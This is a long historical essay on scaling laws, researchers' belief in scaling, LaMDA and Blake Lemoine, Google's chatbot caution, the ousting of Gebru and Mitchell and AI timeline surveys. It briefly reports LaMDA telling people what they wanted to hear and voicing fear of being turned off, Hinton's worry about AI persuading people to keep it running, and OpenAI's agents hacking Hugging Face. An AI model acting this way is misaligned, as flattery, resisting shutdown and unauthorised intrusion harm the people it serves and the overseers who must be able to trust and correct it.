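Their belief rested partly on measurements that Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who was working with OpenAI, published with Sam McCandlish and colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and recorded each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the loss fell along an almost straight line as the models grew. This means that loss is a power of size:

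L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076.

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that Kaplan and colleagues estimated from the data. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16%. The percentage is the same whether the model starts with a million or a billion parameters, provided there is enough training text.

A 16% fall in loss matters more than it seems to, because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If the loss starts at 3.0, perplexity drops from about 20 to about 12. But halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters and, because the exponent for computation was even smaller, at 0.05, about a million times as much computation.

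The design of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. This result favored groups with large budgets over researchers who had made their careers by inventing better designs.

Kaplan and colleagues were careful about how far the line would extend. They had no solid theory of why it was straight. They knew it had to level off, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and two of their own equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, still treats such laws as "a local empirical model". Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most additional computation on bigger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that the amount of training text should grow as fast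 as the model. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat a DeepMind model four times its size.

Above all, the law predicts loss, not particular skills. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than the biggest model in the 2020 study, and the formula predicts that its loss would be about 30% lower. That reduction doesn't imply that the model can translate a sentence after reading three examples. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades but can't be used to predict which technologies will drive it.

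Dario Amodei, who supervised the study and now runs Anthropic, compared the problem to weather in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*). He said a statistical average is easy to predict, but the weather on a given day is not. He added that skills that seem to appear suddenly may develop gradually. A model's probability of giving the right answer to a sum can climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it answers correctly. A simple calculation shows how steady improvement can look like a new ability. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it is right 59% of the time.

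### When they came to trust scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, held a version of this belief before anyone had tested it with measurements. In 2012 he helped to build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. He explains in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* that a large, deep network can represent a good solution to a hard problem, and that finding that solution takes a big data set and a lot of computation. It was unclear whether such a network could be trained at all until James Martens, another of Hinton's students, showed that it could with a new training method. After that, Sutskever says, "you make it big. You find the data and you will succeed."

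Amodei told Patel that he formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017. He had come from another field to join Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, where his job was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He tried the simplest changes, such as adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and the system kept improving steadily. He calls this beginner's luck. A young academic, who has to come up with ideas that look clever, would have had little reason to spend months adjusting the same few settings.

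At first Amodei assumed the pattern applied only to speech. Then he met Sutskever, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn", and over the next few years he saw the same pattern in video games and robotics. GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, convinced him because it had learned only to predict text but needed just a little further training to do quite different tasks, which he describes as "halfway to everywhere".

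In an interview early in 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Patel that he had set out his views on scaling in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of computation, the amount of data, the breadth and quality of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. He may have written it in 2018, since he also says that GPT-1 had just appeared, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June of that year. Either date is well before GPT-3.

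He was less certain than this makes him sound. He told Patel that when he saw language models scaling in 2019, he thought success was "a 50/50 thing", though much likelier than other people believed.

It is harder to date when Kaplan changed his mind, but his January 2020 paper is better evidence than any recollection because he put his view in print before the outcome was known. He and his co-authors concluded that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better", and thanked Sutskever for comments on a draft. OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later, with Kaplan, Amodei and Sutskever among its many authors.

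### From scaling to Anthropic

Confidence in scaling gave some of these people a reason to worry. Amodei told Patel that predicting text teaches a model facts about the world but does not determine what the model should value. He therefore expected scaling to bring knowledge and skill, but did not expect it to bring good values. Anyone who holds this view has a strong reason to start working on safety early.

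Amodei, Kaplan and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later told *Fortune* that the group believed more computation would keep improving the models with almost no limit, but that scaling alone would not make them safe. Chris Olah, one of the company's seven cofounders, led research into what happens inside a network when it produces an answer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this work had no commercial value for about the first four years.

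Not everyone who believed in scaling became alarmed about AI. Andrew Ng, who ran the group where Amodei first saw the pattern, remained unconvinced of the danger. Others were alarmed but kept building AI. Anthropic has trained ever larger models since it was founded, arguing that careful companies should be among the leaders. Bengio's letter of October 2026 asked its employees, among others, to leave.

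### LaMDA inside Google

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, had the experience in 2021 that many people had with ChatGPT a year and a half later. In 2015 his team worked on predicting the next word for a phone keyboard. He told MIT's Poggio Lab that he never expected this kind of prediction to produce general intelligence and knew nobody who claimed it would. He assumed some special structure was missing, which he calls "pixie dust".

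Then Agüera y Arcas stayed up late talking to LaMDA, Google's conversational model. He says it was very dumb by later standards, but it could write a short working function that was not in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a term he had just invented. He concluded that the rest would take more scale and some adjustments, and he wondered why more of his colleagues weren't shocked. PaLM's explanations of jokes had no such effect on Hinton, perhaps because he was asking whether digital networks learned better than brains, whereas Agüera y Arcas had been waiting for such a sign of general ability.

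Agüera y Arcas (2022) made his view public six months before ChatGPT's release, writing in *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness*, an essay for *The Economist*, that he "felt the ground shift" under his feet. He told LaMDA a story in which a girl, Lucy, gives a dandelion to a boy, Mateo, who squashes it while another boy, Ramesh, looks on. LaMDA suggested that Lucy might feel slighted and that Ramesh might be pleased she was learning what Mateo was like. Such an answer requires some model of what one child thinks about another. Gary Marcus replied "Nonsense" (*Google's AI is not sentient*) and maintained that such systems only match patterns.

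One dialogue picked by an enthusiast proves little, and Agüera y Arcas conceded that LaMDA also made absurd mistakes. He made a stronger argument in another 2022 essay, where he claimed that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". If Marcus thinks pattern matching falls short of understanding, he has to name something that a pattern matcher will always get wrong, and fewer candidates remain.

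Two days after the essay in *The Economist*, Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that another Google employee, Blake Lemoine, had come to think LaMDA was a person. Lemoine had been testing it for hateful language since the previous autumn. In April he sent executives a document entitled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", in which LaMDA said it was afraid of being turned off. Agüera y Arcas and another executive examined his claims and rejected them. Lemoine brought in a lawyer to represent LaMDA. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

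When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like one, so it had told her what it thought she wanted to hear. That explanation undermines his own evidence, because LaMDA may also have been telling him what he wanted to hear when it described its fears. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive, according to Michigan Public (2022). LaMDA deeply impressed both Lemoine and Agüera y Arcas, but only Lemoine treated its statements about itself as evidence.

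### Why Google held its chatbots back

Google had a chatbot it could have released more than two years before ChatGPT. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), a republished *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes how the engineer Daniel De Freitas began building it as a side project. Google first described it in 2020 under the name Meena. De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, wanted to release at least a limited version. Executives refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked the two men to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 to found Character, a company whose chatbots play famous people and invented characters.

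Several things made the executives nervous. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users got it to praise Hitler. Google had its own public disputes over AI ethics. It also had a search business to protect, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Lemoine says that Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 and dropped the plan because of the internal controversy over his claims. That August it let the public try LaMDA only in a few structured scenarios.

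At a Google staff meeting shortly after ChatGPT's release, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, Entrepreneur reports. He was also worried about bias and about models that "make stuff up" when unsure, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022). Google cofounder Sergey Brin said in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025) that the company had invested too little in scaling and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

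Google's caution therefore came partly from principle and partly from having a lot to lose. This matters for Hinton's change of mind because he had trusted Google to be careful, but a company that holds back to protect its search business will stop holding back once a rival threatens that business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

### What the insiders did not expect

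OpenAI's staff knew what their model could do but misjudged how people would respond to it. John Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that he had expected it to gain a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity". His colleague Jan Leike called the reception overwhelming. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT's popularity* (2023), OpenAI's executives told *Fortune* that they were also surprised, and that they had released ChatGPT publicly as a last resort after earlier setbacks. Sutskever said the company's expectations could not have been lower, but that ChatGPT "allowed machine learning researchers to dream" (Marketing AI Institute).

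These researchers made the mistake partly because they had used language models every day for years and had stopped noticing how strange they were. Developers had also been able to pay for a similar model, which had caused little excitement. The scaling laws describe errors in predicting text, so they could not help forecast what millions of people would do with a free website.

GPT-4's capabilities surprised some experts. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, gave some of its researchers early access in the autumn of 2022. Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues published the results in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI, which they defined as a system with broad abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level.

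They made up odd problems that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen in training. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The version they tested had learned only from text, yet the result was recognisably a unicorn. When they deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, it put the horn on the head. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, with the laptop on top. This is close to the everyday physics that LeCun had said no model would learn from text.

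The group also documented failures. GPT-4 miscounted the prime numbers between 150 and 250, but counted correctly (18) when told to list them first. Bubeck and colleagues thought this showed a lack of planning.

The paper is good evidence that GPT-4 could handle unfamiliar problems and weaker evidence for the claim in its title. The researchers admitted that their approach was informal and subjective. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same early version, and Microsoft had billions of dollars invested in OpenAI. But the surprise seems to have been real. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, told the *New York Times* that he was very sceptical at first, then frustrated and perhaps even afraid, because he could not tell where the abilities came from.

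### Do insiders believe in scaling because it pays?

People at OpenAI and Anthropic own shares that gain value when investors believe in scaling, which is a reason to be suspicious of their optimism. Sutskever partly conceded this to Patel in 2023, saying that optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said companies love scaling because buying more data and computation is a low-risk investment, while paying researchers to look for a new idea may produce nothing.

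The best reply is that the leading believers committed themselves before they knew the result. Those who later became rich from the belief had not yet made that money when they adopted it in 2017. Amodei gave his hypothesis even odds in 2019, when most of his profession would have given it much lower odds. Even in the mid-2022 survey, few NLP researchers thought scaling would be enough. Kaplan and colleagues also published a formula that any well-funded rival could check.

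This shows that they were sincere, but not that they reasoned well. Someone who sees a 50% or even a 10% chance of enormous success can sensibly stake a career on it while expecting to fail. The people now giving interviews are also the ones whose bets succeeded. Others committed just as early to symbolic reasoning or robotics, but interviewers rarely ask them about those choices.

Financial interest doesn't always lead companies to hype their AI, either. Metz (2022) remarked in *No, Google's AI is not sentient* that technology companies constantly exaggerate what their AI can do, yet Google hurried to play down LaMDA. In 2022, Google had business reasons to look responsible and unexciting.

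The early believers no longer agree with one another. In 2026 Amodei told Patel that he still held his original hypothesis and progress had been within a year or two of what he expected, though he had not foreseen how far ahead AI would get in programming. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* accepts that Amodei is not misrepresenting his past views, but argues that he has been too quick to predict the spread of AI programming. Amodei had admitted other mistakes to Patel in 2023. After GPT-3 he suspected that further scaling might not be the best use of computation. He had also once thought that AI would pass through the range of human ability quickly, but it overtook people at some tasks while failing badly at others.

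Sutskever, who persuaded Amodei to believe in scaling, now says the age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025. He told Patel that the supply of text for training will run out, that he doubts another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, a research company with far less computing power than OpenAI, so his new opinion suits his interests, as his old one did. Brin, who has one of the world's largest supplies of computing power, similarly told Stanford eCorner that better algorithms had contributed more than scaling over the past decade.

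## AI ethics researchers' criticism of the pioneers' late alarm

In 2020, researchers at Google and the University of Washington wrote a paper about the harm that larger language models might do. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's Ethical AI team, and both had lost their jobs by February 2021. When Hinton's warnings about the same technology drew wide attention in 2023, they and their allies were angry that he had not spoken up for them and that he called their concerns less serious than his own.

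### The "stochastic parrots" paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Emily Bender, a linguist, had also co-written the octopus thought experiment. The group reviewed published research and raised four main objections to building ever larger models.

- **Cost.** One estimate put the emissions from developing a translation model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person causes in 57 years. This was an extreme case, because it included an automated search for the best design. Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to bear the effects of climate change when nobody was building such models for their language.
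- **Training data.** A huge collection of web text over-represents the people who write most online, and a model learns their prejudices. The group wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.
- **Wasted research.** Chasing test scores with models that do not understand language takes effort away from building systems that might.
- **False impressions.** Readers assume that fluent text has a mind behind it. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. They called it a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning random.

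"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that extremists could use language models to fill message boards with invented sympathisers, and that people could trust fluent text that was wrong. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning", as "attack them".

The group did not warn that machines might take control. Gebru had earlier written, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world". She said she worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers.

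### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) reports that the paper had passed Google's internal review when an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made its review process more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave at a later date. She also emailed a list for women in Google's main AI laboratory, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately.

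Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper had ignored too much relevant research. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition supporting her, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google fired her on 19 February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data (Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021)). The same day, it finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure but did not publish the findings. The paper came out in March and listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

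Google complained about both women's conduct, which makes it hard to say exactly why each lost her job. But Kacholia ordered the paper withdrawn before that conduct took place, so the conduct cannot explain the order.

### What the critics said in 2023

The pause letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, whose four listed authors objected in a statement published through the DAIR Institute, which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (quoted in Axbom 2023) and that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers, according to the institute's summary, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

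Hinton left Google a month later. On 2 May, CNN (2023) asked him whether he wished he had given more support to whistleblowers such as Gebru. He answered that they had "rather different concerns from mine", that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had organised protests at Google against a military drone contract. She says Google forced her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said the harms he ranked lower were existential for the people suffering them. Mitchell told the Associated Press that Hinton was "skipping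 over all of those things to worry about something farther off" (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). Fortune (2023) reported that Gebru compared the AI boom to a gold rush.

The critics accused Hinton of staying silent while colleagues lost their jobs, and of taking attention that earlier critics had deserved. They also argued that speculation about extinction distracts from present harm and gives AI companies free publicity.

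### Hinton's silence

In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Hinton said that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her case because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. This is a fair reason for not taking a side on whether she resigned, but he could still have objected to the order to withdraw a reviewed paper.

Hinton's remark to CNN suggests that he also found it difficult to speak out from inside Google. Whittaker replied that people can only raise concerns effectively if it is safe, and that those who stay quiet are "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns". Hinton was famous, in his seventies and working half-time, so he had less to lose than Gebru. Samy Bengio, Yoshua Bengio's brother, who had managed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, resigned in April 2021. Grant, Eidelson and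 Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that he was leaving to pursue other opportunities, so his resignation may not have been a protest.

The criticism of Hinton's silence is therefore largely justified, but it has little bearing on his later warning. In 2020 he still thought digital networks were inferior to brains, so he was not hiding a fear of them to protect his job. The criticism also does not apply to Yoshua Bengio, who had never worked for one of the large technology companies.

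### Credit for earlier warnings

AI ethics researchers had found harm well before ChatGPT. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for white men. The "stochastic parrots" paper also described much of what worried Bengio in the spring of 2023, including propaganda that is cheap to produce and machines that people mistake for humans. Whittaker thought the public had paid less attention to such warnings because they mostly came from women, particularly Black women. She summed up the reaction to Hinton as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

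Her complaint is fair about bias and disinformation, but Gebru had not expressed Hinton's main fear. He was afraid because he had concluded that language models understood a great deal and learned better than people, whereas Bender and colleagues had argued that the models understood nothing. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had anticipated his fear, and Bengio did credit Russell.

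The claim that language models only stitch words together is hard to reconcile with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026. The warning that people would imagine a mind behind the text has held up much better, as Blake Lemoine's campaign for LaMDA showed within 18 months. That warning does not depend on whether models understand anything.

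Bengio had also worked on present harms before 2023. He helped start the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, and O'Brien notes that he had warned for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. He told the Associated Press that both the short-term and long-term dangers were very serious.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers divided each sample into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its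 benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in one style so that only the content would differ. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of people who read nothing.

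| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first row and the +0.18 were statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it, although it had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Participants in all four groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

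This is good evidence that people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, which have fixed staff and budgets. The participants also answered after reading only five headlines, whereas the critics were complaining about months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the question contested and notes that the experiments leave open any effect on funding and regulation.

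Officials did spend time on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public judges risks, notes that the subject reached the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. But European lawmakers were also speeding up their negotiations on general AI rules, so attention to extinction did not stop work on other dangers.

Companies were already neglecting present harms before extinction became a common subject in the news. On the day the pause letter made the news, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire AI ethics and society team. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had eliminated Twitter's ethics team after buying the company in 2022. News coverage of extinction therefore cannot have caused these cuts.

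AI researchers also kept worrying about present harms. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of economic inequality. Some signatories of the pause letter had similar worries. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the interviewers for *Why They're Worried* (2023) that he feared propagandists would use AI to "manipulate the political landscape".

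Hinton later told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", but that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat to humanity. His ranking is reasonable if seriousness means how bad the worst outcome would be, but where to put effort also depends on how likely each harm is and whether anything would reduce it. The critics could name remedies, such as documenting training data and testing products for bias, whereas Hinton told CNN that he had no solution. So there was a good case for spending more on present harms in 2023 even if Hinton was right about the danger.

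### Fear as publicity

In June 2022, Gebru and Mitchell were already accusing companies of exaggerating their systems' abilities, writing that "there are profit motives for these narratives" (AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022)). Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, extended the charge to fear of AI in a *Scientific American* article in August 2023. *The AI Con*, Bender's book with Hanna, treats such fears as "symptoms of the hype" that companies use to justify taking people's data and devaluing their work.

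Some of the evidence supports the critics. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while selling AI, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI.

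But AI companies disagreed about whether to encourage the fear. Meta's chief AI scientist ridiculed it, and so did Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the transformer and runs the AI company Cohere. Gomez called the warnings "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Whittaker was right that Hinton had money in AI start-ups, but one of them was Cohere, so Hinton's warnings contradicted the message of a company he partly owned.

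Companies that warn about extinction may also dislike the rules that such warnings encourage. Rolling Stone cites a TIME report that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. Even if the companies gain from the fear, that does not show that the danger is imaginary, just as a medicine may be dangerous even if its maker boasts about how strong it is.

### Where the two sides stood by 2026

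Hinton had come closer to his critics on corporate power. He told Fortune that short-term profit drove the companies' owners. According to The Daily Beast, he told CNN that "the tech lobby would rather have no regulations" and that President Trump's attempt to prevent them was "crazy". In June 2024 he, Bengio and Russell endorsed an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risk. This protection was similar to what Whittaker had said Gebru and Mitchell lacked.

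In 2025, civil rights groups and organisations worried about AI catastrophe also joined in opposing a proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. The groups could cooperate because both needed governments to be able to make rules, whatever they thought the rules should be for.

Experts' priorities also combined concerns from both sides. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most over five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), which was Whittaker's main concern, and disinformation (22.1%).

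Bender had not changed her mind by May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). She said they drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Two months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company Mitchell had joined after Google. The hack makes the claims of power much better supported than Bender allowed, but her point about what the companies prefer not to discuss is still valid.

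The remaining disagreement is mostly about what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. Whittaker told Fast Company that there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument requires only a system that pursues goals and is clever enough to persuade people to leave it running, whether or not it is conscious. Freire and colleagues, who share Bender's worry about treating chatbots as people, propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can act with some independence but need not have human-like intentions. Someone who accepts that description can agree with Bender that there is no mind behind the text and still share Hinton's fear.

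## How far forecasts of human-level AI moved in 2023

In 2023, Hinton and Bengio both revised their forecasts to put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, while LeCun was less specific.

| Person | View before 2023 | Forecast in 2023 | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or longer, as he recalled in May 2023 | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" (May) | AI smarter than people |
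| Bengio | "Decades to centuries", as he recalled in August 2023 | 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence" (August) | Human-level AI, which he did not define |
| LeCun | Language models were the wrong method (2022) | Years, perhaps decades | Human-level AI |

Hinton and Bengio gave their earlier forecasts from memory, and the figures vary between accounts. In March 2023 Hinton told CBS News that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, rather than the 30 to 50 he gave elsewhere. Bengio's other accounts range from 50 years to as many as 100. Both men clearly shortened their forecasts a great deal, but nobody can say by how many years.

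The ranges also mean different things. Bengio gave a 90% interval of 2028 to 2043 but no median. If he thought human-level AI was as likely to take half as long as his median as twice as long, the median would be 10 years, or 2033. Hinton attached no probability to his range. LeCun's answer would fit almost any date from the late 2020s to past 2050.

The researchers were also not all forecasting the same event. LeCun means a system with every human capability, including physical ones, which might arrive decades after a program that is better than people at intellectual work. Forecasters who expect someone to score their answers have to define the event first, but people answering a journalist don't, so it is a mistake to treat these remarks as forecasts in the strict sense.

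In August 2025 Hinton again told CNN that 5 to 20 years was a reasonable bet. He probably uses the phrase to mean "fairly soon, but I'm unsure", since taken literally it would mean his window had moved back from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045 during two years of rapid progress. LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer, so his range still overlapped with Hinton's.

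### The surveys of conference authors

The research group AI Impacts has better evidence, because it asked large numbers of AI researchers nearly identical questions before and after ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues surveyed 738 people between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and 2,778 between 5 and 24 October 2023. Both surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement also came between the two surveys. A similar 2016 survey provides an earlier comparison.

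Some respondents forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups forecast when this would become feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the technology.

| Combined forecast of a 50% chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
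| Machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier over the next 14 months or so. The date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier over the same period, after moving later between 2016 and 2022.

The 2022 survey covered two conferences, while the 2023 survey covered five conferences and a journal. This could have distorted the comparison, but the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

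The other forecasts moved much less. The date for a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task went from 2029 to 2027. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

Scale explains part of this difference. Respondents expected most of the specific tasks within about ten years, so a one-year shift is a tenth of the wait, while a 13-year shift is about a third of the wait until 2060. But the big changes were mostly in the broad, distant questions, where respondents had the least specific evidence. AI Impacts notes that respondents expected full automation of AI researchers' own job about 25 years sooner than in 2022. This pattern fits a general impression that AI was moving faster than expected better than it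 fits a careful revision task by task.

### How 1,714 answers became one date

No respondent had to say "2047". Grace and colleagues calculated it from the answers of the 1,714 people who forecast when machines would outperform people at every task:

1. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve gives that person's probability, Fᵢ(t), that the milestone will have arrived by year t.
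3. For each year, they averaged everyone's probabilities: F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
4. They found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Suppose one researcher gives human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so the combined median date is 2040, even though the two researchers strongly disagree about whether it will arrive by then.

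Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data to see how much the choice of curve matters. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three points a respondent gave. In one case a respondent gave a 90% chance by a certain year and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors mostly cancel out when the forecasts are combined, and better-fitting curves barely changed the combined result.

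The choice of averaging method affects the far end of the forecast much more than the middle. Under the original method, the chance that machines can do every occupation does not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents thought it would take an extremely long time or never happen. Adamczewski tried taking the median of everyone's probabilities instead. The 50% dates hardly changed, but the forecasts became more concentrated. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

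### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues worded every question about dates in two ways and assigned one at random to each person. Half of the respondents named the number of years until a given probability. The other half gave the probability of arrival within a given number of years. The median answers, from Adamczewski's reanalysis, contradict each other:

| Wording | Every task | Every occupation |
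|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task typically said in 20 years. Those asked for the chance of this happening within 20 years typically said 30%. Curves fitted to the answers reached 50% after 17 years (2040) for the first group and 34 years (2057) for the second.

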